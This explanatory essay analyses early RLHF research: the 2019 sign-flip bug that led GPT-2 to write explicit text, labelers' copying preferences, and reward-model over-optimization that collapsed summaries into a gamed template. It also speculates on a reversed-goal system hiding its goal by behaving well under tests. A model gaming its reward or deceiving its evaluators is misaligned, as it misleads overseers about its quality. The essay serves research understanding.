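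Carelessness may not fully explain the 2019 labelers' judgments on Reddit, because the reference summaries also changed between 2019 and 2020. For the 2020 dataset, researchers kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, after finding that those under 16 tokens were usually poor. They also kept only posts from Reddit forums that a general reader could follow. Ziegler and colleagues reported no such filtering. Some of the references that lost to lead-3 in 2019 were probably weak, although it is hard to believe that 97% of them deserved to lose.

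The 2020 comparisons suggest that preferring copied text is not necessarily a sign of haste. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people chose whichever of two summaries had copied more from the post. For pairs written by the smaller supervised model, labelers chose it 58% of the time and the researchers, who had good reason to judge carefully, chose it 62% of the time (±4). This is probably because weak models make mistakes when they paraphrase. The labelers' rate was 56% for pairs from the larger supervised model and 53% (±2), close to chance, for pairs from the larger model trained on human feedback. On news, it was 50%.

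This doesn't clear the 2019 labelers, but it means they would still have preferred copies to some extent however well they were trained, because the models so often got things wrong in their own words.

### Did the copying stop because of the labels?

The 2020 models copied much less than the 2019 model, which had copied 71% of its Reddit sentences whole, but the researchers had changed the measure of copying, among other things. For the new measure, bigram overlap, they found the longest series of neighboring word pairs in a summary that also occurs in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divided its length by the total number of pairs in the summary. A summary made entirely of copied sentences in their original order would score close to 100%, so the 2019 model would probably have scored at least 70% on Reddit.

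| Model | Reddit, 1.3 billion parameters | Reddit, 6.7 billion | News, 1.3 billion | News, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example summaries in its input | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Supervised, then trained on human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Most of the drop came from supervised training on Reddit summaries, before any labeler had influenced the models. That training cut the overlap on Reddit by 18 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. Training on human feedback, using the same labels for both, then lowered it by another 3 points in the larger model but raised it by 4 in the smaller one. On news, which neither had trained on, the effects were slightly bigger in the same directions. The larger model can presumably paraphrase with fewer mistakes, so copying helped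 it less. Stiennon and colleagues gave no margins of error for these figures, so the 3- and 4-point changes may not mean much. The new labels did not reliably make the models copy less.

Bigram overlap also detects copying that a reader might not notice. The larger feedback model summarized the post about the missed schedule in three sentences. Two of them, "I royally screwed up" and "What can I do to redeem myself?", come from a single sentence of the post and would count as copied whole under the 2019 rule. The summary is still good, and labelers gave it 5 out of 7 overall and 7 for accuracy.

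The 2019 experiments make it hard to credit better labeling with ending the copying. When Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a supervised model, copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, with the same hurried labelers, instructions and online collection. In 2020 every feedback policy also started from a supervised model, so these policies would probably have copied little even with the old labels.

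Separating the two causes would require training a policy from the pretrained model on the 2020 labels, without the supervised step. Stiennon and colleagues did not report such a run. Their list of differences from the 2019 project includes larger models, batched collection, high agreement with labelers and "some algorithmic modifications", but not the supervised start. They also lowered the summary limit from 75 tokens to 48, which leaves room for only about two copied sentences and makes it harder to cover a post by copying.

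The better labels very likely improved the summaries, since they taught the reward model something closer to what the researchers wanted. But little copying remained for them to fix, and the new labelers had preferences that a model could exploit. OpenAI reported that these labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models responded by writing up to the maximum length. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the reference summaries 70% of the time on Reddit, and 65% after the researchers adjusted for length.

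## How did a flipped sign produce the worst text instead of nonsense?

Unlike the copying summarizers, which wrote what their labelers had chosen, a policy in another of the 2019 runs learned to write what the labelers had instructions to reject. Ziegler and colleagues reported that while refactoring their code (reorganizing it without intending to change what it does), they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

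"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" explains that a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent text, but this bug reversed the KL penalty as well, so training still kept the model close to natural language. It calls the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

That paragraph and a nearly identical one in OpenAI's 2019 post are the only first-hand accounts. The researchers published no samples from the run, no date, no faulty code and no settings, such as the strength of the penalty or the number of labels. They also did not say whether labelers were reading the model's output while it trained. We therefore have only the researchers' word for "quickly" and "only", the two words that make the story striking. There is little reason to doubt them, since the story embarrassed them and the algebra leads to much the same result.

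### Why explicit text and not sad text?

The researchers wrote that the model "optimized for negative sentiment", so the run must have belonged to the positive-sentiment task. The instructions for this task ranked sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text lowest, rather than gloomy text. They told labelers to treat such text as "strongly negative" and not to choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude".

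Labelers might pick a gloomy continuation if the other three are gloomier, but they should never pick an explicit one unless all four are explicit. The reward model has to predict these choices. Under its formula, a continuation that scores one point below three equal rivals still has an 11% chance of being picked, while one that scores four points below has a 0.6% chance. The model therefore has to give explicit text a very low score to predict that labelers will almost never pick it. Flipping the sign turned that very low score into the highest one available.

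The instructions for the other three tasks do not mention explicit text. The same bug in the vivid-description task would probably have produced flat, abstract prose and would not have become famous.

GPT-2 also had to be able to write such text. For the style tasks, OpenAI had given it extra training on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, before any reinforcement learning. The model could evidently already write something close to such text. In one of the paper's samples, a character says "You didn't come here, wearing that", and the zero-shot model continues with "sexy little dress".

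Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they had told labelers to give explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published experiments labelers only picked the best of four. The researchers may have been writing loosely, or the bug may date from the earlier version that used ratings, but explicit text would have come last either way.

### Which sign flipped?

The description is puzzling if one takes it literally. The correct reward was R = r − β log( π / ρ ), so flipping the sign of both terms gives

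−r + β log( π / ρ )

which is simply −R. This would pay the policy for moving away from natural language, and it should produce nonsense.

The paragraph makes more sense if "the reward" in its first sentence means all of R. Negating R turns the penalty into a bonus, which explains why the researchers expected incoherent text. If the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty inside R, the two flips cancel for that term, and the policy receives

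−r − β log( π / ρ )

This is an inference, since nobody has the faulty code to check. But it is the only interpretation in which the penalty still worked as a penalty, as the researchers reported. The result is the same as if someone had negated only the reward model's score.

The best policy under this formula follows from the earlier derivation, with −r in place of r:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( −r(x, y) / β )

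The starting model's probabilities ρ still make gibberish unlikely. Among the remaining outputs, the exponential now favors those the reward model scores lowest, so the text stays fluent but becomes as bad as the reward model can detect.

Under −R, all outputs still balance at ρ · exp(r/β), the policy the researchers wanted, but that policy now scores worst instead of best. The score rises as the policy moves away from that point, and it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on one string.

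That string will almost certainly be nonsense. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so at every step at least one token has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257. A continuation of 24 such tokens has a log probability of −260 or lower. If β is 0.3, a policy that always writes this string gets a bonus of at least 78 points for its distance from the starting model. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so they can hardly offset that bonus.

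The researchers' automatic control of β would have made things worse. For the sentiment task, they raised β by up to 2% per update whenever the KL divergence was above its target. This pulls the policy back when the KL term is a penalty, but when the term is a bonus, it rewards the policy more for moving further away. At 2% per update, β doubles about every 35 updates.

### What happens with no penalty at all

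The run without a KL penalty, described earlier, had the right sign but ended in gibberish. In the published samples, the policy wrote the same string of happy words after a passage about a woman's love for a man, a line of banter about clothes and a question about an exploded aircraft.

With the bonus for randomness, the outputs varied slightly more but were still strings like "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the name Liam turned up in them for no apparent reason.

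So a policy can end up producing gibberish without a bonus for leaving natural language, as long as nothing prevents it from leaving. The policy with the flipped sign also ignored its prompts, but its text stayed grammatical, as one would expect if the penalty was still working.

### A small worked example

An invented example shows how a rare kind of text can become dominant. Suppose GPT-2's continuations come in only three kinds, with the probabilities and scores below, and β = 0.3. The last two columns give the best policy under the correct reward and under the reward with the score negated.

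| Kind of continuation | Starting probability | Reward model's score | Best policy, correct sign | Best policy, flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0 | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Happy | 1.99% | +2 | 94.1% | almost 0 |
| Explicit | 0.01% | −4 | almost 0 | 98.4% |

With the flipped sign, explicit text gains a factor of exp(4/0.3), or about 617,000, relative to ordinary text. It starts at 1 in 10,000, so its weight becomes about 62, against 0.98 for ordinary text. Adding a gloomy kind of text with a starting probability of 2% and a score of −1 would barely change this. Gloomy text would start out 200 times as common as explicit text but end up with less than 1% of the probability.

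The flipped policy diverges from the starting model by about 9 nats. The target for the sentiment task was 10 nats, so the penalty would have allowed it. A policy that always writes one kind of text must have a divergence of at least −log p, where p is the starting model's probability of writing that kind. Ten nats is enough if p is at least 1 in 22,000. The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so the policy could diverge more on a scene in a police station if it diverged less on a love scene.

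A tighter limit would have reduced the bug's effect without eliminating it. At 6 nats, the target for the description task, the best policy under the flipped sign in the example still writes explicit text about 72% of the time.

A policy can only learn to favor text that it sometimes produces. If 1 in 10,000 continuations were explicit, the first would appear after about ten batches of 1,024, and a full run had nearly 2,000 batches. That fits the researchers' remark that the model learned quickly, although reinforcing milder text along the way may also have helped.

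The example treats all ordinary text as equally good and assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, which the 2019 policies usually did not. The real probabilities are unknown, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers, because a text's probability under the optimal policy depends exponentially on its score.

### What the released code adds

OpenAI did not release the part of the code that would settle this question. Its *lm-human-preferences* repository contains code to train reward models and policies from existing labels but not the code that gathers labels, and OpenAI tested it only on the smallest GPT-2 model. The released code must be a corrected version, because it trains policies that do well.

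*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, describes a reproduction of the two style tasks that closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code. In that code, the KL term applies to each token, the reward model's score applies only to the last token, and the two are added together. Negating the sum would flip the KL term as well as the score and produce gibberish. Fluent, bad text requires a sign error in the score alone, or two errors that cancel in the KL term.

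The post itself shows how easy it is to get this sign wrong. In its worked example, a three-token response has a score of 0.4 and log-probability differences of −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351 between the current policy and the starting model. The post multiplies the differences by β and adds them to the score, although a penalty should be subtracted. With the code's initial β of 0.15, the printed formula gives a total of 0.44 when it should be about 0.36. This is presumably a slip in the explanation, since a program with that error would not have matched OpenAI's curves. But the two totals look equally plausible, so a reader could easily miss the mistake.

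Hugging Face also found that two popular software libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, implement the Adam optimizer slightly differently. With identical settings, PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's in the first updates, by one estimate of the KL divergence. With a larger GPT-2, one sentiment run reached a KL divergence of 17.5 nats, when the target was 6.

A researcher could catch that error by watching the KL divergence. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from an online textbook on this kind of training, likewise warns that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. But the 2019 bug would have passed this check. If β adjusts itself to hold the divergence at 10 nats, a policy learning to write explicit text and one learning to write happy text will produce nearly the same divergence curve. The gibberish that the researchers expected from a flipped reward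 would have been easier to notice.

### Was it reward hacking?

"Reward hacking" is an awkward term for this bug, partly because a flipped sign makes the policy worse from the first update. When a policy exploits a flawed score, quality usually improves before it falls. With a flipped sign, stopping early only limits the damage.

The remedies also differ. Better labels, a more accurate reward model and more training would be sensible responses to a policy that exploits a flawed score. Here they would have made the output worse. The instruction meant to keep explicit text out had led the reward model to score such text low, as intended, and the flipped sign trained the policy to seek low scores.

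A simple test would have caught the bug before training. At the start, the policy and the starting model are the same, so the KL term is zero and R should equal the reward model's score. Computing R for one happy continuation and one explicit one would have shown a higher R for the explicit one. A second test could check for an error in the penalty by raising π for a fixed output and confirming that R falls.

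### Could a labeler have stopped it?

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, modeled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker who sees a defect can pull to stop the assembly line. They suggested that any labeler should likewise be able to stop "a problematic training process".

This proposal works only if labelers saw what the policy wrote during training. In an offline run, they would have seen only the starting model's text and had nothing unusual to report. The researchers ran the sentiment task both online and offline. The proposal suggests that the faulty run was online, but the researchers did not confirm it.

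If the run was online, the labelers could object only by picking the least bad of four continuations, because they had no option to reject them all. If all four were explicit, that choice would have trained the reward model to score one above the others, but not to treat all four as unacceptable. No number of such choices could have changed this, because the model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores.

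The online system had something close to an emergency stop, because it paused training whenever it had received fewer labels than its schedule required. If every labeler had refused to continue, the run would have halted, but one labeler's refusal would have had no effect because the work would have gone to someone else.

Labelers might not have known when to pull such a cord, however. Most were freelancers working for Scale who had no contact with OpenAI's researchers, and they may not have known that their answers were steering a model as it trained. Their instructions had also prepared them to see explicit text occasionally, so a freelancer who saw a handful of such continuations could reasonably have rejected them and moved on. To recognize a fault, someone would have needed to see that nearly all of the model's new text was explicit.

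The researchers were already collecting data that could have caught the bug automatically. In online runs, some comparisons contained two continuations from the starting model and two from the current policy, so that the labels would show how often the policy won. A policy that had learned nothing would win half the time, while one that wrote only explicit text should almost never win. An untrained policy would lose twenty times in a row only about once in a million times, so a program could have stopped the run after a few dozen of these labels, even with the usual half-hour delay and nobody awake.

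The Andon cord also conflicts with the researchers' plan to switch to batched collection, because no labeler would be watching during training to pull it. The labelers would find the problem in the next batch, which is soon enough if a bad run wastes only computer time.

### What later retellings added

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the bug on a code refactor, but did not say who made the change, which character was changed or what time of day it happened. Popular versions of the story often add that a researcher deleted a single minus sign, sometimes just before going home for the night. A single deleted sign in front of the reward model's score could explain the result, but the researchers wrote that the bug also affected the KL penalty.

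Some versions of the story describe labelers rejecting explicit text all night while the code rewarded the model for producing what they rejected. That could have happened only in an online run, where the researchers kept retraining the reward model on new labels. In an offline run, the reward model was fixed before the policy started to train.

The researchers' phrase "maximally bad" needs qualifying, because the policy found text that the reward model scored very low and that the starting model was reasonably likely to write. Labelers had judged happiness and offensiveness in short passages of fiction. Training on their choices did not teach the reward model to recognize most kinds of harmful text, such as dangerous instructions, so the flipped sign did not push the policy toward them.

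### Could such a bug be catastrophic?

People who worry about AI risk see the 2019 bug as a small example of how an ordinary programming error could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. They argue that most mistakes in a powerful system's goal would leave it indifferent to people, which could be disastrous but would give it no reason to make them suffer. A system that had accurately learned what people value, and then pursued the opposite, would have such a reason.

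The 2019 system was far from perfect, yet flipping the sign of its reward still produced the worst text. Skeptics argue that this kind of failure requires almost everything else to go right, because a sign error in a system with a poor grasp of human values would just make it useless. This is a good point, and a flipped reward usually does have that effect, but here the reward model only had to recognize one kind of text that labelers always rejected, not understand human values in general.

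A second reply is that people would notice and switch the system off, but they may see much less clumsy early behavior when a system gains its abilities before its goal. A system that learned from nothing on a reversed goal would behave strangely while it was still too weak to do damage. To hide its goal during training, it would first have to learn how to deceive, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy. GPT-2, however, could already write fluently before the researchers introduced a reward, and the reward then changed what it wrote within a single run, without anybody noticing.

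There is less reason to worry after training. The faulty policy could only write short continuations, and the researchers saw the problem as soon as they read them. A reversed goal is also one of the easier faults to find, because the system does badly at the task it was trained for. To be dangerous, a system with a reversed goal would have to act on the world during training or behave well whenever someone tested it. GPT-2 could do neither, and the episode is no evidence about how likely either would be in a more capable system.

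Engineers already know about sign errors, which may make them rarer, but the 2019 team almost certainly knew of the danger too and still made one. Some of the disagreement is about whether a very small chance of an extremely bad outcome should influence decisions at all. That question matters less here because checking the sign of a reward before a run takes only a few minutes, and avoiding a wasted run is reason enough to do it.

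## What did heavy optimization do to the 2020 summaries?

In 2020 the code was correct and the labelers were well trained, but the summaries still turned bad when Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy too far against a reward model. They did this on purpose, to learn how far they could go before the reward model's scores became useless.

Batched collection made this more urgent than in 2019, because the reward model now stayed fixed while the policy wrote about a million summaries, and labelers judged none of them until the run ended.

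### Loosening the penalty

The researchers trained policies with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. They trained them all against the same reward model, an early 1.3-billion-parameter version that the paper calls rm3.

Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries for the same posts. The researchers plotted each policy's win rate, and the win rate the reward model predicted, against the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model. The prediction depends on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two summaries, so a lead of one point gives a predicted 73% chance of winning and a lead of four points gives 98%.

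The paper gives these results only as a chart, so the numbers here are approximate. Without any optimization, the policy won about 40% of comparisons. It did best at a divergence of around 10 nats, where it won about 60%. After that it got steadily worse, and at about 250 nats it won fewer than 20%. The reward model's prediction rose throughout and ended close to 100%.

Stiennon and colleagues described the reward model as "anti-correlated" with human preferences under the heaviest optimization. Past the peak in summary quality, policies with higher reward model scores usually wrote worse summaries.

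OpenAI also located the peak by predicted reward. The best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring summaries higher than almost any human-written one. Its training data included few examples like these, so its scores were mostly extrapolation.

OpenAI's main reported models had divergences of 14 to 18 nats, so the researchers stopped optimizing long before the collapse. Labelers preferred even the smaller model's summaries to the references 61% of the time. They gave the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

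Over a full 48-token summary, 18 nats means the policy typically made each token it chose about 1.5 times as likely as the supervised model did. At 250 nats, the factor is about 180.

The chart is limited evidence because it covers only one reward model, and the researchers did not publish the same curve for the final version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that researchers had often seen this effect but had not measured it carefully, because human labels are expensive.

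### Summaries at 250 nats

The paper's appendix prints summaries from the policy at about 250 nats, and OpenAI used one of them in its post. In the Reddit post behind that summary, a 28-year-old man who snowboards and surfs asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", says this is harming his fitness "personally and academically", and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls".

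Stiennon and colleagues wrote that such summaries were long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies but still reflected the rough gist of the post. That description is generous to this summary. The age, the hobby and the man's interest in it are right. But he never says that he has put gymnastics off for logistical reasons, and he doesn't mention his studies or a policy that anyone could change. The summary also omits his question, which is whether 28 is too old.

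Janus (2022) pointed out in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that the other summaries follow the same pattern. Janus is the pseudonym of a researcher then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The policy filled in a template in which a person of a given age is stubbornly postponing something, this is "negatively effecting" their life, and they want help. Misspellings such as "postponees" recur across summaries. Janus was impressed by how well the template fits almost any post that asks for advice.

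One summary that Janus quoted ends with a plea to change the bad policy "at work now pls halp". Janus wondered, apparently as a joke, whether this showed situational awareness, since "policy" is also the technical name for the model in training. The word almost certainly has its ordinary meaning here, as in a complaint about an employer.

The template is a different kind of failure from the 2019 gibberish, which was unrelated to the prompt. A summary has to match its post to score well, so the 2020 policy kept some details of each post and fitted them into the same template.

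The model may also have dropped small words to save room. The gymnastics summary has 34 words and almost no articles or pronouns, while two sensible summaries that OpenAI printed with it have 20 and 25. Coverage of the post was the labelers' top criterion, and summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so leaving out small words made room for more content. Such summaries may have scored well because they looked thorough. The paper does not test this explanation.

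### What the reward model overrated

Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. These tests show what kinds of mistakes a policy could exploit.

The reward models did well on most of the researchers' tests. In one, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and the smaller one did so 79.4% of the time. Other people who judged the same pairs chose the improved version 84.1% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The larger model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one did so 92.9% of the time. The reward models were evidently sensitive to meaning,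 at least in ordinary summaries.

The reward models were worse at picking the better summary when it was the shorter one. When an improving edit also shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was less than half of people's.

Part of this bias came from the labelers' own preference for longer summaries. But most people recognized these edits as improvements even though they made the summary shorter. The reward model had learned that longer summaries usually won comparisons, and it gave length more weight than people did.

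A cruder test compared the title of a post with the same title printed twice. Repeating a title adds no information and makes the summary worse, but the larger reward model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time. Labelers would rarely have seen exact repetition, so the training data contained little evidence that it was a fault and plenty of evidence that longer text was better.

Many posts in the training data came from advice forums, where "What should I do?" is a natural way to end a summary. In the third test, the researchers added this question to reference summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves and usually aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model usually scored the summaries higher with the question than without it.

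The added question also makes the summary longer, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the request from the effect of length. Rewarding either would push a policy toward the degenerate summaries, which are long and end by begging for help. The man who wanted to do gymnastics did ask for advice, but "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls" seems closer to an exaggerated "What should I do?" than to his question.

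This connection is only suggestive, because the tests used the final reward models, while the degenerate policy was trained against rm3. The smaller final model is the closer match, since rm3 was the same size and came from the same project.

### Why quality rose before it fell

Mistakes in the reward model do not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose that a summary's score is its true quality plus an error, r = q + e, and that among the supervised model's summaries the error has nothing to do with quality. The best policy multiplies each summary's probability by exp(r/β), which is the same as

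exp(q/β) · exp(e/β)

The second factor favors summaries that the reward model overrates, but it does so equally for good and bad summaries. The first factor still favors good summaries, and more strongly as β shrinks. With errors of this kind, average quality would therefore keep rising, though by less than the reward model predicts.

The heavily optimized summaries ended up worse than the supervised model's, so the reward model's errors must have been related to quality. It must have scored some kind of bad summary very highly. The policy did not find such summaries immediately, probably because the supervised model almost never wrote them.

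An invented example shows how this produces a peak. Suppose that 90% of the supervised model's summaries are ordinary and score 0, and 10% are good and score 1. A third, bizarre kind scores 3, but the supervised model writes it with a probability of only e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵. With β = 0.2, the best policy writes good summaries 94% of the time and practically never writes a bizarre one. With β = 0.02, almost all its summaries are bizarre, because their two extra points of score now outweigh their tiny starting probability. The switch happens at a β of about 0.026, where the KL divergence jumps from about 2 nats to 80.

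Improvements that the supervised model already makes fairly often incur little penalty, so a policy under a strong penalty will mostly find those. The policy needs a weak penalty to reach text that the supervised model would hardly ever write, and the reward model has had the least training on such text.

The real curve declined gradually, partly because the policy could not jump straight to summaries it would never sample. Each update made slightly odd summaries more common, so the next batch contained some odder ones. There were probably also many kinds of flawed summary between a good one and the final template, each a little more overrated than the last.

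### Picking the best of N

A policy can be optimized against a reward without any training. In best-of-N, the researchers sample N summaries of the same post from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a later blog post, recommends this method for studying over-optimization because it is reliable and easy to analyze. The blog post uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. If someone keeps sampling until a particular kind of summary appears, the divergence is the negative logarithm of that kind's probability, which is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand summary.

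A short calculation gives the divergence for best-of-N. Let F be the share of the supervised model's summaries that score lower than a given summary, so a summary at the 99th percentile has F = 0.99.

1. A given summary is the best of N if all the other N − 1 samples score lower. The probability of this is F^(N−1).
2. Any of the N samples could be that summary, so best-of-N multiplies its original probability by N · F^(N−1). With N = 4, a summary at the very top becomes four times as likely and one in the middle becomes half as likely.
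3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the summaries that best-of-N keeps, or log N plus N − 1 times the average of log F.
4. For the best of N samples, the average of log F is −1/N.

The result is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 512, this is 6.24 − 1.00, or about 5.2 nats. For N = 4, it is only 0.6.

Stiennon and colleagues used this formula, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it gives only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula assumes that no two samples tie, but a language model can write the same summary twice. If a model always wrote the same summary, best-of-512 would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero. Exact repeats should be rare for summaries of several dozen tokens, so 5.2 nats is probably close.

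Best-of-N could not have produced the summaries at 250 nats. By the same formula, reaching 14 nats, the low end for OpenAI's final models, would take about 3 million samples per post, and reaching 250 would take about 10¹⁰⁹.

Stiennon and colleagues found that when a best-of-N policy and a reinforcement-learning policy had the same average score, labelers rated them about equally, but the reinforcement-learning policy had diverged further from the supervised model. So 10 nats of divergence represents a different amount of progress for each method, and the divergence at which one goes wrong is a poor guide to when the other will.

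### ROUGE peaked sooner and lower

The researchers used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE. Best-of-N suits this comparison because it depends only on how a measure ranks the samples, so the scales of the two measures don't matter, and for a given N the formula gives the same divergence for both.

The researchers drew up to 2,048 samples per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. These were the final reward models of both sizes and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version, presumably rm3, trained on about 75% as much data. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the reference summaries.

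Optimizing for ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. Their quality peaked at a smaller N than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Stiennon and colleagues pointed to this when they discussed the fall in quality under heavy optimization, since it meant that over-optimization was already a problem before the learned reward. Researchers had also reported similar behavior from learned rewards in robotics.

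ROUGE scores a summary by its overlap with the reference, and the labelers were comparing the summary with that same reference. A summary with a perfect ROUGE score would be a copy of the reference, so it could at best tie with it. A reward model scores summaries without the reference, so it can favor one that is better than the reference.

ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. When labelers compared two summaries from supervised models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Labelers' agreement with another automatic measure, the probability that a supervised model gives to the summary, fell to 50% or less.

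The learned reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained policies, even though those policies had been trained to score well with a reward model. Some decline in agreement was to be expected. A policy optimized for a score mostly writes high-scoring summaries, so the remaining differences between two of its summaries are small or of a kind the score does not capture.

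### Labels for the next reward model

The researchers also used optimized summaries as training data. For each Reddit post, they took summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model, simple baselines and the original poster. They sent pairs of these summaries to labelers, then trained a new reward model on both the new and old comparisons. The comparisons used to train rm4 included summaries optimized against its predecessor, rm3, by both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling.

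This gives the reward model examples of its own mistakes. Suppose rm3 scores padded summaries too highly. A policy trained against it will write many of them, labelers will often reject them, and rm4 will learn to score them lower. rm4 would learn this much more slowly from random summaries by the supervised model, because few of them would be padded in the way that rm3 overrated.

The extra data seems to have mattered mostly because of the kind of comparisons it added, rather than their number. In the same paper, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1 percentage points. If rm3 had about three quarters of the final data, the last quarter should have added less than half a point to rm4's accuracy through its size alone.

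The paper does not show how much rm4 improved, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the range of penalties. Tests of the final reward models suggest that retraining did not fully fix the problem. Those models were trained on the optimized samples, yet the larger one still underrated shorter summaries and the smaller one still rewarded the misplaced "What should I do?".

Labelers' own preferences may be one reason these biases lasted. If people tend to pick the longer of two summaries, comparing more long summaries will further train the reward model to favor length, up to the point where padding becomes obvious. Retraining can correct the reward model's errors about what labelers prefer, but not the labelers' own biases. It also corrects only the mistakes that the last policy exploited, so a policy trained against rm4 may find new ones.

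### The sentiment model and the wedding parties

A similar story circulates about a model trained for positive sentiment. It comes from Janus, who heard it from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on the OpenAI projects. Janus introduced the retelling with the words "something like this", so it is a paraphrase of what Christiano said.

In this account, people at OpenAI accidentally over-optimized a GPT policy against a positive-sentiment reward model, and the policy then described a wedding party whatever prompt it received. The story usually led there in a way that made sense, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party. Christiano said they had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had not looked into it further.

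Neither the 2019 paper nor OpenAI's post about it mentions weddings, and Janus gave no date, samples or settings. The run can't have been quite like the published sentiment experiments, because their 24-token continuations left little room to move a story to a wedding and describe the party. The text also stayed coherent, so the run presumably still used some KL penalty.

The story is plausible because labelers for the sentiment reward picked the happiest continuation, and a wedding is happy whether it follows a love story or a police interview. When a reward depends little on the prompt, the best answer is much the same for every prompt. Under the summarization reward, a policy at least had to mention the person's age and hobby.

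Janus suggested that the section break might be an early example of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position with more options, since the new story is not bound by the old one. A simpler explanation is that novels often contain section breaks. If the starting model gives a break a reasonable probability and almost anything can follow one, then a break lets the model get from an unhappy scene to a wedding while incurring little KL penalty. Janus predicted that over-optimized models would use breaks more often when the prompt offered no natural route to the favored ending. We would expect the same under the simpler explanation, so observing it would not show which explanation is right.

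## Has the rise and fall in quality proved to be a general pattern?

The 2020 curve could not show whether the pattern was general. The fall in quality might have been specific to one early reward model or to 48-token summaries, and checking would have meant paying labelers to judge policies trained against many reward models.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided the cost in 2022 by replacing the labelers with a large reward model. The experiment had four steps:

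1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT, its models for following written instructions. They called it the "gold" model and defined its score as true quality.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
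4. They optimized a policy against each small model, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score as they went.

The gold score rose and then fell, as the labelers' judgments had in 2020. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

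R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They were less sure of the other formula near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

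The paper shows the fitted constants only in charts, so the table below uses the reinforcement learning formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Quality climbs fast, stays close to its peak from about 4 to 16 nats, and then falls below where it started. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far. In nats, that is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, whatever α and β are. The 2020 policies peaked at around 10 nats, so by this rule they should have lost all their gains by about 74 nats. That fits the very poor result at 250 nats, although the 2020 chart shows win rates rather than scores.

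### What moved the peak

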